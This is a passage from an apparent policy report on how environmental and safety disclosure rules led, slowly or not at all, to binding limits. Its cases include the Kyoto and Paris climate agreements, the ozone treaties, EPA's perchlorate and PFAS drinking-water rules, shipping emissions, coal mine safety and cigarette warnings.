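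Yet the same negotiators had already accepted the principle of binding limits. In July 1996, ministers in Geneva issued a declaration, based largely on the American position, that called for "legally binding, medium-term targets". Russia and the oil exporters' group OPEC objected outright, and Australia and New Zealand complained that nobody had defined "legally binding". As evidence, the ministers cited the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, which had found a discernible human influence on the climate. Evidence that emissions were dangerous had to come from scientists, because national reports could show only how much a country emitted.

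The inventories made the limits measurable. A country can't tell whether it has met a cap of 5 percent below 1990 levels unless it knows what it emitted in 1990, and the Berlin conference had asked Annex I countries for yearly figures starting with that year. That is not enough to put the Kyoto Protocol in the middle grade, because governments had chosen 1990 as the base year in the convention, before any country had reported under it, and there is no sign that the inventories made the caps stricter or looser.

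Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. Industrialised countries accepted individual caps that would together have brought their emissions about 5 percent below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no caps, as governments had agreed in the Berlin Mandate.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. According to Morrissey's report, American negotiators were saying more than a year before Kyoto that any goal the country was likely to support would require developing countries to participate too, although the Berlin Mandate had ruled out new commitments for them. Many members of Congress already considered the mandate flawed because of that exemption. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any agreement that bound only the richer countries, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected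 the protocol.

Without the United States, the protocol nearly failed. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Russia's ratification met that condition, and the protocol came into force in February 2005. Canada, which had accepted a 6 percent cut but was going to miss it by a wide margin, left in December 2012. Japan and Russia declined caps for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment creating that period came into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

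The enactment interval was five years and seven months. The effective interval is harder to determine. Thirteen years passed before the protocol came into force, 16 before emissions first counted against a cap, and 20 before the first period ended and a country could definitely have exceeded its cap. Sixteen years is the fairest figure, because from 2008 every extra tonne used up part of a country's allowance. That figure applies only to the countries that stayed in the protocol. The United States, the world's largest economy, never accepted a cap under it.

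### Why the ozone limits came faster

The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution and the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer started in much the same way as the climate convention.

| | Air pollution | Ozone layer | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention adopted | 1979 | 1985 | 1992 |
| First limits adopted | 1985 | 1987 | 1997 |
| Limits in force | 1987 | 1989 | 2005 |
| First year the limits applied | 1993 | 1989 | 2008 |
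| Enactment interval | almost 6 years | 2½ years | 5½ years |
| Effective interval | 14 years | 4 years | 16 years |

The air-pollution treaty grew out of a dispute between the Nordic countries and Britain, whose sulphur emissions drifted across the North Sea and fell as acid rain. Gehring describes how the Nordic countries raised the issue in one international body after another from the 1960s on, until East and West, looking for something to agree on during the Cold War, adopted a convention in 1979. It required members to cooperate and report but set no limits on emissions. The parties to the 1985 sulphur protocol agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, the United States and Poland, all large emitters, did not join the protocol.

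The 30 percent cut was easier for some members than it sounds. France was already replacing coal and oil with nuclear power, and West Germany had ordered its large power stations to cut emissions in 1983, after alarm about its dying forests. For these countries the protocol largely confirmed reductions that were coming anyway, so its six-year enactment interval probably overstates what the treaty process achieved.

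The ozone case has the shortest interval and the least evidence that reporting mattered. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which set the first limits, in September 1987. The convention did not come into force until September 1988, so reports filed under it cannot have prompted those limits. Gehring notes that governments often begin work on the next treaty before the first one is in force. The convention did give negotiators a forum and a defined problem.

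The Montreal Protocol froze the production and use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and then required industrialised countries to halve them by the end of the 1990s. Gehring records that 58 states and the European Community attended the conference, but only 25 of the states, along with the Community, signed at once. These signatories were enough to start with because they included most of the major polluters. Members then tightened the protocol in 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999, and created a fund to help developing countries comply.

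Four differences between the problems help to explain the speed:

- *Producers.* A fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could control the supply by regulating those companies. Sulphur dioxide came from many more sources, though large power stations and smelters accounted for much of it. Anyone who drives a car, heats a house with gas or keeps cattle adds to greenhouse gas emissions.
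- *Substitutes.* Manufacturers could already replace CFCs in most spray cans, which the United States had required in 1978, and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for other uses. Power stations could burn low-sulphur coal or fit equipment that removed sulphur from their exhaust gases. In 1997, nothing could replace most coal, oil and gas at a similar price.
- *Cost.* CFCs were a small part of the economy, while fossil fuels supplied most of its energy. Tim Wirth, the senior American official at the Geneva talks, rejected the European and island proposals for rapid cuts because he thought they would interrupt economic growth and harm energy producers. The climate convention itself asks members to consider the needs of countries that depend heavily on income from fossil fuels.
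- *Scientific evidence.* British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments had adopted the Vienna Convention. The discovery alarmed the public and probably sped up the talks.

The last of these differences is a less convincing explanation than substitutes and cost. Researchers firmly tied the ozone hole to CFCs only after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while climate negotiators had the IPCC's finding of human influence two years before Kyoto. On the question of cause, the climate negotiators arguably had a better scientific case than the ozone negotiators, but they got weaker limits. Substitutes and cost affected what governments were willing to give up once they had accepted the science.

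It is impossible to tell from three treaties how much each of the four factors contributed, because all of them favoured faster action on ozone than on climate. The treaties do cast doubt on Gehring's suggestion that countries' interests in big environmental problems are often symmetrical, meaning that all countries must take similar measures and enjoy similar benefits. This fits ozone fairly well but not climate, where Saudi Arabia and the Marshall Islands had very different amounts to lose from a limit on oil.

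### Paris and the return to disclosure

After Kyoto, governments stopped trying to negotiate each other's caps. The Paris Agreement is a legally binding treaty that governments adopted in December 2015 and that came into force in November 2016, according to the Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). Its binding obligations are mostly procedural, and each country chooses its own target. According to Manila Bulletin's *What the ICJ says on nations' climate duties* (2025), the agreement obliges each country to "prepare, communicate, and maintain" a national climate plan with a target.

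Under the Paris Agreement, a country that promises to cut its emissions by 30 percent by 2035 must submit that promise, report its emissions and progress, and let outside experts examine the report. It does not break the agreement if its emissions fall by only 20 percent, whereas exceeding its cap would have broken the Kyoto Protocol.

By the definitions used for the other cases, the Paris Agreement combines disclosure with verification. Once Kyoto's caps had expired, the climate regime therefore had no negotiated limits on national emissions, 28 years after governments first adopted a reporting duty. A move from disclosure to binding limits can be reversed, and measuring only the time until a limit is adopted would miss this. The change also had the advantage of wider participation. Kyoto's caps applied to a shrinking group of countries and never to China or the United States, while nearly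 every country joined the Paris Agreement, probably because it let them set their own targets.

Openness was meant to partly substitute for limits on emissions. Countries have to submit a new target every five years, and each one is supposed to go further than the last. Other governments, campaigners and voters can compare a country's promises with its emissions and with its neighbours' promises. A government that looks bad by comparison may promise more. Gehring describes this pressure, which is similar to the pressure newspapers created when they used the Toxics Release Inventory to shame the worst polluters in a state.

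It is hard to test whether reporting under the Paris Agreement leads countries to set tougher targets. Almost every country joined within a few years, so researchers have no good comparison group, the same problem that weakens studies of the 1933 and 1934 securities acts. There has also been little time for an effect to appear. Countries' first reports under the Paris rules were due at the end of 2024 and their next round of targets in 2025, so the reports could have influenced only one set of targets. A country may also set a tougher target because solar power has become cheaper or its government has changed, rather than because of outside pressure.

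Estimates of future warming offer only indirect evidence of the reports' effect. Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026) cites a UN estimate that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, while The Brussels Times gives 2.6°C from Climate Action Tracker, a research group. The agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C and, if possible, to stop at 1.5°C. These figures show that countries are doing too little to meet the goal, but not whether they would be doing even less without the reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* concludes that the latest conference, in November 2026, produced few meaningful commitments, though the group campaigns for much stronger action.

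Reporting also creates pressure only if governments keep reporting. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that the United States withheld its emissions data from the UN for the first time under President Trump, and that EPA was moving to end its domestic greenhouse gas reporting programme. The United States was still a member of the 1992 convention and had a duty to report, but it appears to have faced no legal penalty for withholding the data.

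### The legal position in late 2026

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It first left during Trump's first term and rejoined under President Biden. It is also leaving the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved with no votes against. OKDIARIO's *Trump abandona la Convención Climática* reports that the UN has received the formal notice, that the exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, and that no other country has left. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives attended the November conference in Turkey to press for renewed cooperation, but, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) notes, their visit did not change the country's legal status.

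While the United States was leaving, the International Court of Justice interpreted the treaties more strictly. On 23 July 2025 it issued an advisory opinion on what international law requires countries to do about climate change. IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* reports that the judges adopted it unanimously and treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's primary temperature goal.

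The opinion limits the freedom that Paris seemed to give countries to set their own targets. According to *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, an Earth.Org article, the court decided that each country must exercise due diligence, meaning a serious effort, so that the targets taken together could hold warming to 1.5°C. On this reading, a rich country that submitted a plan to let its emissions grow might have broken the law even though it filed its paperwork correctly.

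The opinion is not a binding limit as defined here, because advisory opinions do not bind governments as a judgment between two countries does, and the court set no figure for any country. The due diligence standard also leaves much room for argument about how much effort is enough. The opinion's main effect may come through national courts, if judges use it to decide whether their own government's target is too weak.

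The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that the court also rejected an argument by some high-emitting countries that the climate treaties alone determine their obligations. The court found that countries also have duties under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, including a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Because obligations do not come only from the treaties, as United Nations University's *Delivering Climate Justice* explains, the United States will still have those customary duties after February 2027. But the duties do not cap emissions, and other governments will have to judge its compliance without the national inventories that the convention required.

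## Reporting with a planned next step: drinking water and shipping

Lawmakers sometimes plan the step that follows a reporting requirement. Since 1996, US law has required EPA to choose unregulated contaminants that water suppliers must test for, and to decide at regular intervals whether to limit any. The first limits from that process came in 2024, almost 28 years later. The European Union (EU) announced in 2013 that it would measure ships' emissions before restricting them, and it brought ships into its carbon market less than nine years after adopting the measurement rule. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, planned a similar sequence but has completed only part of it.

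### A duty to decide and a duty to regulate

A duty to regulate requires an agency to adopt a limit by a certain date. A duty to decide requires it only to choose whether to adopt one, so the agency can comply by deciding against any limit. A duty to study, such as the one Congress gave the SEC in 1935, does not require a decision.

In 1986, Congress directed EPA to regulate 83 drinking water contaminants within three years and at least 25 more every three years after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)*. The quota applied whether or not another 25 contaminants needed limits. At that rate, EPA would by now have owed about 300 limits on top of the first 83, but it has regulated only 100 contaminants since 1974. The schedule proved unworkable, and in 1996 Congress replaced it with a duty to decide whether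 to regulate particular contaminants.

A duty to regulate can succeed. EPA eventually finished the air-toxics standards that Congress ordered in 1990, probably because the law gave the agency a fixed list of pollutants and existing controls to copy.

### How the drinking-water cycle works

Every five years, EPA must publish a list of unregulated contaminants that it knows or expects to occur in public water systems. The 2016 list had 97 chemicals or chemical groups and 12 microbes, according to ASDWA's *Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA) Regulatory Development Process* (2019), a fact sheet from the association of state drinking-water officials. Where national data are missing, EPA can require water systems to test for up to 30 contaminants in each five-year round. In 2019 this requirement covered every system serving more than 10,000 people. The testing program is a disclosure regime because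 a system that finds a contaminant must report it but can keep delivering the water.

EPA must then make a formal decision, called a regulatory determination, on whether to start writing a limit for each of at least five contaminants on the list. A contaminant has to meet three conditions: it may harm health, it occurs often enough and at high enough levels to matter, and a limit would offer a meaningful opportunity to reduce the risk. By law, EPA's head alone judges whether the last condition is met.

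If EPA decides to regulate a contaminant, it must propose a limit within two years and normally make it final within another 18 months. Water systems then usually get three years to comply. On that schedule, the limit would become enforceable six and a half years after the decision.

Few contaminants get that far. The table below counts each positive decision in the round that first tested for the substance.

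| Monitoring round | Substances monitored | Positive decisions | Final limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2001–2005) | 26 | 1 (perchlorate) | 0 |
| 2 (2008–2010) | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (2013–2015) | 30 | 4 (PFOA, PFOS, PFHxS, PFNA) | 4 |
| 4 (2018–2020) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (2023–2025) | 30 | 1 (HFPO-DA) | 1 |

The five rounds of testing had 141 entries, some of them for substances EPA had tested for before. EPA decided to regulate six substances, and five of them have individual limits. A seventh, PFBS, is limited only as part of a mixture. In 2026, EPA proposed removing three of the five individual limits and the mixture limit.

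Most final decisions were not to regulate. PEER (2026), a campaign group for public employees who work on the environment, counted 38 of these. This is not by itself a sign of failure, because finding almost none of a chemical in the nation's water is a good reason not to limit it. EPA can also reconsider a refusal. PEER notes that the agency decided against regulating the industrial chemical 2,6-dinitrotoluene in 2008 and has since put it on the 2026 candidate list.

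The weakness in the design is that EPA chooses which five contaminants to decide on, so it can meet the quota with easy refusals and leave the difficult cases for later. In 2014, for example, EPA announced that it was inclined to regulate strontium, a metal that can weaken children's bones. In 2016 it issued four refusals, one short of the required five decisions, and postponed the final decision on strontium, which it still has not made.

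EPA was also late. The first set of decisions was due in 2001 and came in 2003. EPA lists the later sets under 2008, 2016, 2021 and 2026, so the gap between the second and third sets was eight years instead of five.

### Perchlorate

Perchlorate is a chemical in rocket fuel, explosives and fireworks that can interfere with the thyroid gland. In 1999, EPA adopted the rule that made water systems test for it. EPA decided to regulate perchlorate in February 2011, which made the final limit due in 2014. EPA had not proposed a limit by then, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued.

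According to EPA's *Perchlorate in Drinking Water*, the agency proposed a limit in June 2019 but decided in July 2020, under President Trump, not to issue one. It withdrew its 2011 decision to regulate perchlorate, saying newer evidence showed that the chemical occurred at harmful levels too rarely to justify a national rule. In March 2022, under President Biden, EPA reviewed the withdrawal and kept it.

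In May 2023 a federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in *NRDC v. Regan*. According to NRDC, two of the three judges held that EPA had no authority to reverse a decision to regulate, while the third thought the agency's reasons were inadequate. The third judge's view would have let EPA try again with a better explanation, but the majority's ruling requires it to write a limit even if it now believes the contaminant fails the legal test.

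EPA signed a proposed rule on perchlorate in drinking water on 2 January 2026, the deadline in a court-approved settlement, according to Water Online's *EPA Proposes New Rule To Address Perchlorate In Drinking Water* (2026). The agency set a health goal of 20 micrograms per litre and asked for comments on possible limits of 20, 40 or 80 micrograms. In the EPA notice, the head of the agency found that the rule's benefits would not justify its costs, but that the court's decision required a rule anyway. In *Advocacy Calls on EPA to Withdraw Proposed Perchlorate Standards* (2026), the SBA Office of Advocacy urges EPA to drop the proposal and seek review of the ruling. The office represents small businesses within the federal government, and many water systems are small.

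The settlement requires EPA to issue a final rule for perchlorate by 21 May 2027. If EPA meets that deadline, the enactment interval will be about 28 years, and the limit will probably not bind water systems until 2030.

The case is the clearest evidence that a duty to regulate can change an outcome. Without that duty, perchlorate would have no prospect of a federal limit in 2027, since EPA did not want to issue one. However, if EPA's cost estimates are right, customers will pay more for water and get little in return. *The Return of Perchlorate*, published by ACSH, an advocacy group often sceptical of chemical regulation, suggests that the main benefit may be to force the clean-up of contaminated military sites.

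The ruling also gives officials who are unsure about the evidence a reason to refuse or wait. EPA can decide not to regulate a contaminant and reconsider in five years, but it can't withdraw a decision to regulate, so refusing or waiting is safer. By PEER's count, the 2026 decisions were all negative, which fits this explanation, but all the decisions of 2003 and 2008, long before the ruling, were negative too.

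### PFAS

The third monitoring round included six PFAS. Two of them were PFOA, once used to make non-stick coatings, and PFOS, once common in stain repellents and firefighting foam. EPA adopted the rule for this round in 2012. In March 2021 it decided to regulate PFOA and PFOS, and in April 2024 it limited each to 4 parts per trillion.

The same rule set limits of 10 ppt for PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA (also called GenX), and a combined limit for mixtures of those three and PFBS. To check the combined limit, a water system divides the concentration of each chemical by its health threshold and adds up the results. The total must not exceed 1. Water with 8 ppt of PFHxS and 8 ppt of PFNA would meet both individual limits but fail the combined one, because the threshold for each is 10 ppt and the total is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

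These were the first limits the 1996 cycle produced. Water systems have until April 2029 to comply. The PFOA and PFOS limits were enacted 12 years after the monitoring rule, and the compliance deadline falls 17 years after it.

The monitoring data probably mattered, since EPA could not lawfully regulate a contaminant without showing that it was widespread, and the third round supplied national figures. But pressure also came from elsewhere. Hoosick Falls, a village in New York, was too small for the third round to cover automatically. In 2014, after his father died of cancer, a resident paid to have the water tested, and the results showed high levels of PFOA. Several states then adopted their own limits while EPA was still deciding. The case belongs in the middle grade because the monitoring gave EPA the evidence it needed for a limit that campaigners and states were already demanding.

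Two associations of water utilities, a manufacturers' group and the chemical company Chemours soon challenged the 2024 rule in court. In May 2025, EPA announced that it would keep the limits on PFOA and PFOS but rescind the rest. Crowell's *EPA Seeks Vacatur of Majority of Biden-Era PFAS Regulations* (2025) reports that in September the agency asked the court to strike down the limits it planned to rescind.

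EPA now argues that the law requires it to finish deciding whether to regulate a chemical before it begins writing a limit. It decided to regulate PFOA and PFOS in 2021, proposed limits in 2023 and made them final in 2024. For the other four chemicals, it issued the decision to regulate and the limits in the same document. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Changes to PFAS Drinking Water Rules* (2026), the agency also cites a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

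The court has not accepted this argument so far. In January 2026 three judges unanimously refused to strike down the four limits, saying the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action" (Snider, 2026, *Appeals court rebuffs EPA’s bid to pull back PFAS drinking water limits*). In March the court also refused to separate the four chemicals from the rest of the case (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Court Denies EPA Motion to Sever Four PFAS Limits From Lawsuit*). Neither order decided whether the limits are lawful.

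On 18 May 2026 EPA proposed two rules. One would rescind the four decisions and the limits that depend on them. The other would let some water systems take until 2031 to meet the limits on PFOA and PFOS. Systems with an extension would still have to test and report, and those at or above 12 ppt would have to take short-term steps to reduce exposure. Neither proposal was final as of 21 November, according to *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026).

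The perchlorate ruling, *NRDC v. Regan*, is an obstacle to the first proposal. Liskow's *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Bid to Partially Vacate PFAS Drinking Water Rule* points out that the ruling limits EPA's ability to reverse a final decision to regulate. EPA in effect replies that it never lawfully made the four decisions, so it has nothing to reverse. The outcome will probably depend on whether the judges accept that argument. The Safe Drinking Water Act also requires a revised limit to protect health at least as well as the one it replaces, which is hard to reconcile with having no limit at all.

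EPA head Lee Zeldin told reporters that the agency would "rescind and restart", and that the new limits might be stricter. HealthDay's *Rollback of PFAS Drinking Water Standards Raises Safety Fears* (2026) also quotes David Andrews of the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, who called the plan a betrayal of public health. If EPA does restart, people whose water contains GenX will have to wait for another decision, proposal and compliance period. Combining the steps in 2024 saved EPA perhaps three years, judging by the time it took over PFOA and PFOS, but a loss in court or a successful rescission could cause a longer delay than that.

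| Step | Perchlorate | PFOA and PFOS | PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring rule | 1999 | 2012 | 2012 (HFPO-DA: 2021) |
| Decision to regulate | February 2011 | March 2021 | April 2024 |
| Reversal | July 2020, overturned May 2023 | None | Proposed May 2026 |
| Final limit | Due May 2027 | April 2024 | April 2024 |
| Compliance | About 2030 | April 2029, or 2031 with an extension | April 2029, if the limits survive |

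### The EU's sequence for ships

In 2013 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a three-step plan for shipping emissions. Ships would first report their emissions, then governments would set reduction targets, and finally a carbon price or similar measure would follow. The Commission preferred a worldwide system run by the IMO and presented its own reporting rule as a contribution to one.

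The EU adopted that rule in April 2015. Starting in 2018, ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) had to track the fuel they burned on voyages to, from and between European ports. Independent verifiers checked the reports. According to the first public figures, released in 2019, these voyages emitted about 138 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2018.

No law required the EU to take the next step. The closest thing to a deadline was in the introduction to a 2018 directive, which said the IMO or the EU should start acting on shipping emissions from 2023. In July 2021, the Commission proposed adding ships to the EU's carbon market. The EU adopted the change in May 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2024.

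In the carbon market, a company must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the EU issues fewer allowances each year. A ferry between two Spanish ports needs allowances for all its emissions, while a container ship arriving from Singapore needs them for half. The EU phased in this requirement, starting with 40 percent of covered emissions in 2024, then 70 percent in 2025 and the full amount from 2026.

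This counts as a binding limit because the total number of allowances is capped, but a loose one for shipping. A ferry company can buy allowances from a power station and emit more than before. A separate EU regulation is closer to a limit on the ships themselves. Since January 2025, it has required the energy ships use to be 2 percent less carbon-intensive than the fleet's 2020 average, and the required cut rises to 80 percent by 2050. Companies that miss the target must pay a penalty.

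The enactment interval was eight years, and the effective interval was eight years and eight months. The reported data shaped the limits but did not prompt them, since the Commission had announced the sequence five years before any ship filed figures. The EU used ships' reports for 2018 and 2019 to calculate how many allowances to add to the market, and the 2020 average in the fuel rule also comes from the reports. The case meets both requirements for the middle grade and is better documented than most.

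The schedule was only part of the reason the EU regulated shipping emissions. The EU already had a carbon market for power stations and factories, so it could add ships by amending an existing law. It made this change as part of a large package of climate laws, much as Congress addressed toxic air pollution in a general revision of the Clean Air Act. A government that wants to act can follow a plan even if nobody can force it to.

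### The IMO's first steps

The IMO began its own sequence in October 2016 by requiring ships above the same 5,000-tonnage threshold to report their fuel use, starting with data for 2019. Governments agreed in advance to collect the data, then analyse it, and then decide whether further measures were needed. This agreement obliged them at most to make a decision, and no court could enforce it.

In June 2021 the IMO adopted two measures that applied from January 2023. One was a minimum standard for the technical efficiency of existing ships. New ships had faced a similar standard since 2013, and many owners of older ships could comply by limiting engine power. The standard is binding because a ship that doesn't meet it can't get the certificate it needs to trade, but it covers the ship's design efficiency, not its total emissions. The enactment interval was just under five years and the effective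 interval just over six.

The other measure grades ships from A to E on their carbon intensity, which is the carbon dioxide they emit per unit of capacity per mile. A ship that scores E in one year, or D three years in a row, must produce an improvement plan, but the rules let it keep sailing even if it scores badly again. The grade is therefore mostly disclosure, like the letter grade in a Los Angeles restaurant window, although shippers and banks may prefer ships with good grades.

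Reported fuel data influenced the grading of ships more than it influenced the efficiency limit. The IMO used the 2019 figures to set the grading scale, but it adapted the limit from the design rules for new ships. The limit therefore belongs in this report's weakest grade.

The scale becomes stricter each year. MundoMaritimo's *Transporte marítimo se aleja de la meta de alcanzar emisiones netas cero* reports that the required cut is 21.5 percent by 2030 compared with 2019, and that this has encouraged owners to fit energy-saving devices. Total emissions have still grown. The article cites an estimate by the consultancy Drewry that shipping emissions were 23 percent below their 2008 level in 2020 but will be only 11 percent below it in 2026, partly because trouble in the Middle East has lengthened routes. The IMO's strategy calls for a cut of at least 20 percent by 2030.

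### The vote on the net-zero framework

The IMO planned to adopt a larger measure in 2025. In April, 63 countries voted for the Net-Zero Framework, which would set two targets, one stricter than the other, for the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel. A ship that missed either target would have to buy "remedial units", priced according to which targets it missed. The money would go into a fund for cleaner ships and poorer countries. The framework partly resembles a tax, because a ship could pay to exceed the targets and there is no cap on total emissions.

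The framework was due for formal adoption at a special session in October 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*, President Trump called the plan a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and threatened sanctions against countries that voted for it. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports that Saudi Arabia then won a vote, 57 to 49, to adjourn for a year. This procedural vote let governments avoid a decision without rejecting the framework.

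The balance shifted slightly in the spring of 2026. DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* counted 55 countries speaking for the framework at a meeting that ended on 1 May, and 51 for reopening or weakening it. But adoption requires two thirds of the parties voting, and 55 out of 106 is barely half. The IMO allowed governments to propose new amendments, scheduled two rounds of working-group talks, and set aside 4 December to resume the special session.

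Opponents kept up the pressure. Shah's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission said she had warned major shipping nations of consequences worth "billions of dollars". The last working-group talks, from 23 to 27 November, ended without an agreed text. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), the IMO then used 4 December, the day it had reserved for the vote, to continue its regular committee meeting.

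That meeting approved an outline for a weaker measure, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline replaces the two targets with one, which would split in two at an unspecified later date, and leaves the size of the cuts open. Shipping companies could also meet their obligations by investing in emissions-cutting projects, and could earn a return on them. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how this would work. The original framework can still formally be adopted, but according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026), it is increasingly unlikely to be adopted unchanged.

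The next talks are in April 2027. A substantially changed text must circulate for six months before adoption, according to the IMO's secretary-general in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) puts entry into force 16 months after adoption. If governments agreed on a text in April, they could adopt it in October 2027 and it could take effect in February 2029, more than 12 years after the reporting duty. Carbon Brief expects ships would have to start complying by 2030.

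Perchlorate regulation went through a longer delay than shipping regulation and a complete reversal, but NRDC could sue EPA and get a deadline. No one can get a court to set a deadline for the IMO's member governments to vote. Tuvalu's foreign minister has talked of taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but a court would find it harder to order governments to adopt a particular treaty amendment than to order an agency to apply a statute.

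If the IMO has not adopted a global carbon price for shipping by 2028, the EU's 2023 directive requires the Commission to report on whether ships should need allowances for more than half of their emissions on voyages between EU and non-EU ports.

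## Regimes that stalled or took decades: coal mines, cigarettes, conflict minerals and US greenhouse gases

Unlike the officials in charge of drinking water and shipping, those running four other American regimes had no plan for the step after reporting. Limits came late, covered only part of the problem or never came. Federal officials began investigating coal mines in 1910 but could not enforce a safety rule in them until 1952. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs in 1965 but did not give a federal agency authority over cigarettes themselves until 2009. Congress ordered conflict-minerals reports in 2010, but no limit appears to have followed. EPA adopted a reporting rule for greenhouse gases in 2009, but no existing power plant has had to meet a federal limit on carbon dioxide.

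This section includes these cases because they were slow. They help correct for the attention that faster cases get, but they can't be used to estimate how often disclosure regimes stall.

### Coal mines

In the decade before 1910, more than 2,000 American coal miners died on the job each year, according to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*. Congress responded by creating the Bureau of Mines, which could do research and investigate accidents but could not inspect mines. Like the FTC's inquiry into utilities, the bureau fits the definition of a disclosure regime only loosely, because it collected the facts itself.

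The Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Act of 1910* traces the plan for the bureau to industry advocates led by Aretas Brooks Fleming, a former governor of West Virginia, and describes safety as a much lower priority for the bureau than productivity. The project collects examples of business opposition to regulation, so it has reason to emphasise this view. *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, a paper on the 1952 law, instead counts health and safety among the bureau's main tasks.

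One of the bureau's first projects was to learn why coal mines exploded. According to the same paper, investigators soon understood the basic causes and how to prevent explosions, and told the industry. But explosions continued to kill miners "with disheartening frequency." Mine owners could prevent many of them by spreading crushed rock to stop coal dust from igniting, but this cost money, and no federal rule required owners to follow the bureau's advice.

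Congress then added powers one at a time, each after more deaths:

| Disaster | Deaths | Law that followed | Federal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monongah, 1907 | 362 | 1910 | Research and investigation |
| Bartley and Willow Grove, 1940 | 91 and 72 | 1941 | Entry to mines, with no standards to enforce |
| Centralia, 1947 | 111 | 1947 | Standards without enforcement, for one year |
| Orient No. 2, 1951 | 119 | 1952 | Orders to leave dangerous mines |
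| Farmington, 1968 | 78 | 1969 | Fines for violations, and limits on dust |

According to MSHA's summary, the 1941 law let inspectors into mines only "to obtain information", which makes it closer to a verification rule than a limit. Under the 1947 law, inspectors could notify the mine's operator and the state of a violation but could not make anyone correct it.

The 1952 act contained the first federal limits that officials could enforce, 42 years after Congress created the bureau. Inspectors could order miners out of a mine in imminent danger, and operators who disobeyed faced a penalty. But there was still no fine for breaking a safety standard. The act also exempted surface mines and mines with fewer than 15 employees. Congress extended the law to small underground mines in 1966 and to surface mines in 1969, 59 years after it created the bureau.

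EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes the 1968 explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, as the catalyst for the 1969 act. The explosion does not explain the whole act, which also limited dust to address black lung, a disease that West Virginia miners had gone on strike over in February 1969.

The disasters explain the timing of these laws much better than the bureau's findings do, which had been available for decades. The findings may have helped shape the laws' content. For example, the 1952 act set stricter standards for "gassy" mines, but miners knew about explosive gas long before the bureau existed. Without a closer match between the research and the standards, this case belongs in the weakest grade.

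Other mines got federal standards much faster. In 1961 Congress authorised the bureau to study injuries and health hazards in metal and other non-coal mines, and let officials enter them to collect information. In 1966 it passed a law that provided for safety standards, some of them mandatory, and let inspectors order miners out. Five years also separated the SEC's study of investment companies from the 1940 act. MSHA's chronology does not show whether the mine study changed any minds, and Congress also had an easier job because it could adapt its coal law.

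### Cigarette labels

In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June, the FTC adopted a rule requiring cigarette packs and advertisements to warn that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer and other diseases.

Congress replaced this rule with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of July 1965. The act required packs to carry a milder warning, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". It required no warning in advertisements and barred the FTC from requiring one until July 1969. States could no longer require a different health warning on packs or any health warning in advertisements, but they could still tax cigarettes or restrict sales to children.

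The FTC's rule was stricter than the 1965 act, but it was also a disclosure rule, and a company could have sold the same cigarettes under either one. Congress therefore replaced strong disclosure with weak disclosure and did not directly replace a limit on what companies could sell.

The first limit came less than five years later, in April 1970, when President Nixon signed a law banning cigarette commercials on radio and television from 2 January 1971. The warning on the pack probably didn't cause the ban, because it contained no information that Congress lacked in 1965. A better explanation is that the bar on FTC advertising rules was about to expire, which forced Congress to return to the subject. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had also proposed a ban in February 1969.

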